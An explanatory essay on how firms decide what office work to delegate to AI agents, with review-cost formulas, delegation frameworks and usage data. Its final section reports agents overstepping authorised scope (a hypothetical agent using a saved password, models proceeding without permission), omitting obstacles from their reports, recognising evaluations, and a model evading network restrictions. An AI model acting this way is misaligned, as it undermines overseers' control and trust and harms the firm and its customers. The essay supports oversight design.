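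The robot had to ask permission before trying a level of autonomy it wasn't yet allowed to use. A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), includes the same limit in its formal definition, so a plan can never use a forbidden level, even if doing so would be more efficient.

When the robot repeated the same delivery, it initially asked for approval before 46% of its actions. By the 150th run, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it did 87.5% of them alone and left the rest to the person. When the delivery changed each time, it needed about 450 runs and 375 pieces of feedback to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere.

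Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually settles on the best level in every situation if it keeps encountering every situation, the person's feedback is consistent, and the best level can be reached through levels the person allows. The robot's abilities must also stay fixed, so an office agent built this way might have to start learning again after a model update.

The system also depends on what the person believes about it. A bookkeeper who approves wrong expense claims will teach the agent that it can do them alone. Even correct feedback is of limited use if the agent can't tell the cases apart. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell which is which. The person's answers would look random to it, so it might keep asking for help with doors it could open.

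## Deciding what to delegate

If an agent can't reliably tell which tasks it can handle, the people who run it have to make that judgment. A firm has to decide which tasks to give its agent, who checks the results, and what the agent is allowed to access or change. The agent's capability envelope is only one input to that decision.

### From envelope to delegation

Suppose the office firm wants to hand its invoice copying to the agent. Its reasoning, spelled out, would go like this:

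1. The agent succeeds often enough at tasks of this kind.
2. This task is of that kind.
3. The working conditions match the conditions of the tests.
4. The firm can tolerate the failures that remain.
5. The agent does the task and nothing beyond it.
6. So the firm can hand the task over.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. A manager who is 95% sure of each one, with independent doubts, should be only 77% sure that they all hold.

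Claims that an agent succeeds "often enough" tend to rest on averages or a handful of trials. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model since November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in one test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That measure is stricter than most developers publish, but five attempts are still too few to show that an agent meets a strict reliability threshold. A longer trial, limited to the kind of task being delegated, is a safeguard against relying on such figures.

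People have to judge whether a new task is of a kind the agent has been tested on, and they judge by what they can see on the screen. A billing enquiry may look like a routine question about an invoice until the third sentence, where the customer mentions that she has lost her job. Holmström recommends a list of triggers that send a case to a person, such as contradictory records, a hint of fraud or a repeated complaint. He also recommends counting how often a case the firm filed as routine turns out to be an exception. This count matters because misfiled exceptions can lower the agent's success rate substantially. If the agent gets 99% of routine invoices right and every exception wrong, and 5% of the "routine" pile are exceptions, its success rate on the pile is 94%.

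Working conditions drift without anyone deciding to change them, and re-testing after each known change catches only some of this. A harder problem is that an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, according to its safety documentation, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Suspecting a test seems unlikely to make an agent copy invoices more accurately, but it could more plausibly make the agent more careful about asking permission. The best available safeguard is to collect evidence from real work while a person still checks it.

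The firm decides which failures are tolerable, but some of the harm falls on others, such as a customer it charges twice. It can cap the damage from any one mistake, and Holmström suggests setting caps by dollar value, type of customer and type of record. The firm can also have a person review the work, but it then has to decide when a review is worth its cost.

The premise that the agent does nothing beyond the task gets the least attention of the five, because a test that checks the result may not show what else the agent did. Firms usually rely on permissions to prevent unwanted actions. An agent without access to the payroll can't alter it, however it interprets its instructions.

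### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the agent's success rate, L the loss from a failure that nobody catches, r the cost of reviewing one job, and d the share of failures that a review catches.

If nobody reviews the work, the average loss per job is (1 − p)L. If someone reviews every job, the firm pays r each time and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses, so the average cost is

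r + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

The review therefore prevents an average loss of (1 − p)·d·L, and the firm should skip it when

(1 − p) · d · L < r

Suppose the agent succeeds 98% of the time, a review catches 80% of failures, and each review takes a bookkeeper 15 minutes and costs $12. If an uncaught failure costs $500, a review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, so the firm should skip it. If an uncaught failure costs $5,000, a review prevents an average loss of $80, so the firm should pay for it. The firm breaks even on reviews when an uncaught failure costs $750.

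The same inequality gives the success rate above which a firm can stop reviewing:

p > 1 − r / (dL)

This is one way to choose the reliability threshold θ for unsupervised work instead of picking a round number.

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Success rate needed to skip review | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 97% | about 100 |
| $5,000 | 99.7% | about 1,000 |
| $50,000 | 99.97% | about 10,000 |

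The last column uses the 3/n rule. Few firms will run 10,000 trials of one task, so when mistakes are expensive, a firm will keep reviewing the agent's work because it can't show that the agent is good enough, even if it is.

Having too few trials can also reverse a decision to skip review. If the 98% success rate comes from 49 successes in 50 trials, the failure rate could be as high as 9.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a review would prevent an average loss of $36 per job even when a failure costs only $500. A cautious firm would keep paying $12 per review until it had more results.

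There is a third option, which is to keep the task. Suppose a clerk charges $40 to do the job and gets it right 99.8% of the time. Leaving out the small cost of running the agent, the average cost per job, including losses, is:

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Agent alone | Agent with review | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $14 | $41 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $32 | $50 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $212 | $140 |

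The agent's success rate is 98% in all three rows, but the cheapest choice is the agent alone in the first, the agent with review in the second and the clerk in the third. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, reach the same conclusion from the economics of contracting, which counts the cost of monitoring a contractor as part of the price. They expect that for some high-consequence work, the cost of monitoring an AI will make a person the cheaper choice.

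### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses the average loss, which can hide a rare but very large one. Suppose most of the agent's failures cost $250, but one in 8,000 sends $2 million to a fraudster who can't be traced. The average loss is still $500, so under the rule the firm would still skip the review. If the agent does 50 jobs a day and fails at one of them, the firm has about a 3% chance each year of losing $2 million, which might close it. It may be impossible to put a sensible figure on L for irreversible harm, such as a leaked medical record. It is safer to require approval for actions that could do such harm, even when the rule favors skipping it.

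The rule also treats each job separately, but agents' failures often happen together. If the agent picks up last year's exchange rates, it may get all 200 of a month's foreign claims wrong. The average loss per job is the same as if those failures were scattered over several years, but the firm has to absorb all the losses at once. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, warns that a flaw in one model can spread at once through all of a company's agents that use it.

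But a small sample can expose clustered failures. If a reviewer catches 80% of wrong claims, and every claim in a batch is wrong, checking three has a 99% chance of revealing the problem. This costs $36, compared with $2,400 to check all 200. So a firm that skips routine review should still check a random sample. Reviewing one job in twenty would cost 60 cents per job, and would also help the firm notice if the agent's success rate had started to fall.

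Review also adds costs because somebody has to redo the job when the reviewer catches a failure, and the reviewer will sometimes reject work that was fine. These costs make review slightly less attractive than the rule suggests, but at a few dollars per job, they matter only near the break-even point.

A larger omission is that d doesn't stay at 80%, because reviewers become less careful when there is little to find. A bookkeeper who spends 15 minutes on each job can review 32 jobs in a day. If the agent is right 98% of the time, about half of those days will contain no mistakes. If it is right 99.7% of the time, about nine in ten will contain none. Improving the agent therefore makes reviewing duller and probably lowers d.

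A heavy workload has a similar effect. If the firm sends the same bookkeeper 100 jobs a day, she has less than five minutes for each. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can manage effectively. They argue that firms need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired and with an acceptably low error rate. The number will differ from task to task.

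Holmström thinks it is a mistake to blame careless individuals. If the screen puts the agent's draft next to a "send" button, and the firm measures staff by how many cases they close, then checking is the slow and slightly awkward option. People also take less responsibility when several of them handle the same work. Those early in the process do less analysis because the agent has done it, and those later on assume that someone has already checked. He recommends tying each check to a specific event, such as a payment about to go out, instead of relying on people to notice when they should be suspicious.

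By the formula, if a failure loses $5,000, a $12 review is not worth paying for when a careless reviewer catches fewer than 12% of failures. The firm would be right to stop paying for that review, but the work would still not be safe without one, because the agent's mistakes cost an average of $100 per job. The firm needs a better review or a different way to do the task. Firms can use the planted errors mentioned earlier to measure d, which most would otherwise have to guess.

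### How much autonomy people grant

People seem to relax their supervision of agents gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed data from late 2025 to early 2026 on the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and on 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models.

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they turn this off. Users changed their habits in two ways as they gained experience.

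| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October and January the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

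Anthropic interprets the two rows together to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but other things could produce the same numbers. People who had bad experiences with automatic approval may have stopped using the product before they became experienced users. Anthropic also acknowledges that those who stayed may have moved on to harder projects, which would need more interruptions anyway.

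Among customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions that served the simplest goals and 67% of those that served complex ones. If agents fail more often at complex tasks, this is roughly the reverse of what the review rule implies. But complex tasks also take longer to review and have too many steps for anyone to approve one at a time.

About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved at some point. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and when Anthropic checked a sample, it found that Claude had sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower than 73%.

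The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Because it is a share of actions rather than jobs, the risk per job can be higher. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions to complete a job would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers, which is a good reason to put the approvals there.

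Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. It warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the 42 minutes is the agent's working time, not a person's. The five-hour estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a user who stops the agent often may simply require a higher one.

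Based on this evidence, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The problem of bored reviewers lends this advice some support. But Anthropic sells these agents, and the study measured how people supervise them, not what share of failures each style of supervision catches. Watching an agent and interrupting it also works only if mistakes are visible in time. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but an accountant may have to redo half of a reconciliation to find out that it is wrong. Anthropic accepts that the shift to looser supervision may be slower in fields like accounting.

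### Three ways to record the decision

If people come to supervise an agent less out of habit, nobody may have decided how much it should be allowed to do. Three proposals from 2026 are meant to make that decision explicit.

The most general framework comes from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They count handing out subtasks as delegation only if authority, responsibility and accountability go with them. The framework describes a task by eleven characteristics, of which verifiability and reversibility are probably the most useful to an office. A firm can give a task to an agent it hardly trusts if the result is easy to check, but if checking is hard, it needs either a trusted agent or a lot of oversight. Tasks with irreversible effects, such as sending an external email, call for stricter limits than tasks like drafting one.

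Tomašev and colleagues' framework also covers agents that delegate to other agents, or to people. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Suppose a manager tells the office agent to clear the overdue expense claims. The agent tells a second agent to "process the overdue claims", and the second tells a third to "approve the overdue claims". Each instruction looks proper by itself, so nobody objects, and the firm pays claims that nobody has examined. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents question a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous in its context.

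The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a document that a firm fills in for each agent system in each workflow. It records what the agent may do, the evidence for allowing it, the controls, the people responsible and when they must reauthorise the agent. The profile distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself how to reach a goal, from its authority, which is what it has permission to do. An agent can't move from design to use, or from a pilot to wider use, until it meets requirements the firm set beforehand.

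The Forum also asks whether a firm needs an agent at all. If someone can write down every step in advance, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain. For example, a firm might well not need an agent to copy figures from invoices that all have the same layout.

The foreword is less convincing when it claims that organisations understand what an agent can do and struggle only to define what it should be authorised to do. Many have seen an agent do a task but haven't tested it enough to know that the task is inside its envelope, so they have both problems to solve.

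Holmström's delegation contract is similar to the Forum's profile but starts from the fact that agents' abilities are uneven. It is an internal record with no legal force, and it places the agent in one of three tiers. In the advisory tier, the agent drafts and a person acts. In conditional automation, the agent acts only when a set list of checks has passed, for example sending a standard reply about an invoice when the ledger entry matches. In delegated execution, it completes a narrow class of cases without prior approval. Moving an agent up a tier is a new decision that requires its own evidence, and the firm can reverse it.

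He also sorts uses of an agent by whether the firm has shown that the agent can do the task and whether the firm has written down the terms.

| | No clear terms | Clear terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability shown** | Don't expand yet: write the terms first | Authorise and monitor |
| **Ability not shown** | Experiment only | Run a controlled pilot |

Holmström considers the top left the most dangerous, because when people see that an agent is useful, they are tempted to give it more work before anyone has set limits. The office agent's expense claims belong at the bottom left. The firm allows the task but has never tested it or set conditions, so by Holmström's scheme the agent should only experiment with copies of the claims.

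| | Tomašev and colleagues | World Economic Forum | Holmström |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | A request from one party to another, whether person or AI | One agent system in one workflow | One agent's authority in a recurring workflow |
| Main concern | Matching tasks, trust and monitoring | Named owners and evidence at each stage | Success at one step taken as proof of the next |
| Most useful for | Chains of agents | Companies with many agents | A manager about to give an agent more freedom |

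All three separate an agent's ability from its authority, and would let that authority grow or shrink with the evidence. They let the firm set the required success rate, which it could take from the review rule. They are still proposals. Holmström's article is conceptual, and the Forum's guide draws on workshops and interviews, so it is not yet known whether companies that fill in these forms have fewer accidents. People may also approve the forms without reading them.

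### Competence and staying in scope

Suppose the office agent is reconciling an expense claim and a hotel receipt is missing. A weak agent would stop there, but a stronger one might find the employee's saved password, log in to the hotel's website and download the receipt. Nobody authorised the agent to use that password, but a test that compares the reconciliation with an answer key would still count it as a success.

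An agent with a wider envelope can do more things wrongly. For example, an agent that can operate a bank's website can send money to the wrong account. An agent that persists when it meets an obstacle can also get past one that someone put there on purpose.

A simple extension of the cost calculation shows how a more competent agent can be worse to employ. Let b be the chance that the agent oversteps its limits on a job, and H the harm when it does. Without review, the average cost per job is

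(1 − p)L + bH

Suppose an update raises the agent's success rate from 90% to 98%, but also raises its rate of overstepping (b) from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a failure costs $500 (L) and an overstep costs $50,000 (H), the average cost of failures falls from $50 to $10 per job, while the average cost of overstepping rises from $5 to $50, so the updated agent costs the firm $5 more per job overall. The firm would be unlikely to notice the increase in overstepping during testing, because 300 trials without an incident show only that b is below 1%.

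OpenAI faced a version of this problem in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found the model better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Neither article reports how often the model overstepped, so the size of the decline is unclear.

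More capable models don't always exceed their authorised scope more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra left its authorised scope more often than earlier OpenAI models. How often an agent stays in scope therefore depends on the test conditions, just as its success rate does, and a firm has to measure each separately.

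OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in the summary that thezvi quotes, rates it level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but finds it more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This affects anyone who reviews an agent's work by reading its summary. If the office agent couldn't open two of the receipts and doesn't mention this, the bookkeeper has no reason to look for them, and d falls even if she is careful.

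After a separate incident in which a model in training got around its network restrictions, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Safin and Balta (2026) argue more generally in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that the less people supervise an agent, the narrower its powers should be, because they have fewer chances to correct it. For example, an agent that monitors new legislation could run unattended if it can only read and report, but one that can file official documents should act only when a person tells it to.

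Narrowing an agent's powers makes it less useful, and some powers are hard to narrow. A web browser, for example, gives an agent access to almost anything with a login page. A firm also can't restrict other organisations' agents, so if the office agent negotiates a late payment with a supplier's agent, the firm controls only one of the two. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, conclude that the safety of such dealings will depend on shared rules and infrastructure that no single organisation controls.

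Many office tasks allow an easier compromise, which Safin and Balta call write staging. The agent prepares a change, which takes effect only after a further step. Safin and Balta point out that a person's approval doesn't make an action more reversible, so the approval has to come before the irreversible part. The firm forbids the office agent to pay approved invoices, although the agent is 99% reliable at it. The firm could instead let the agent assemble the day's payments in a batch for the bookkeeper to release. She would then check the account numbers and amounts the bank is about to receive, instead of relying on the agent's description of them.
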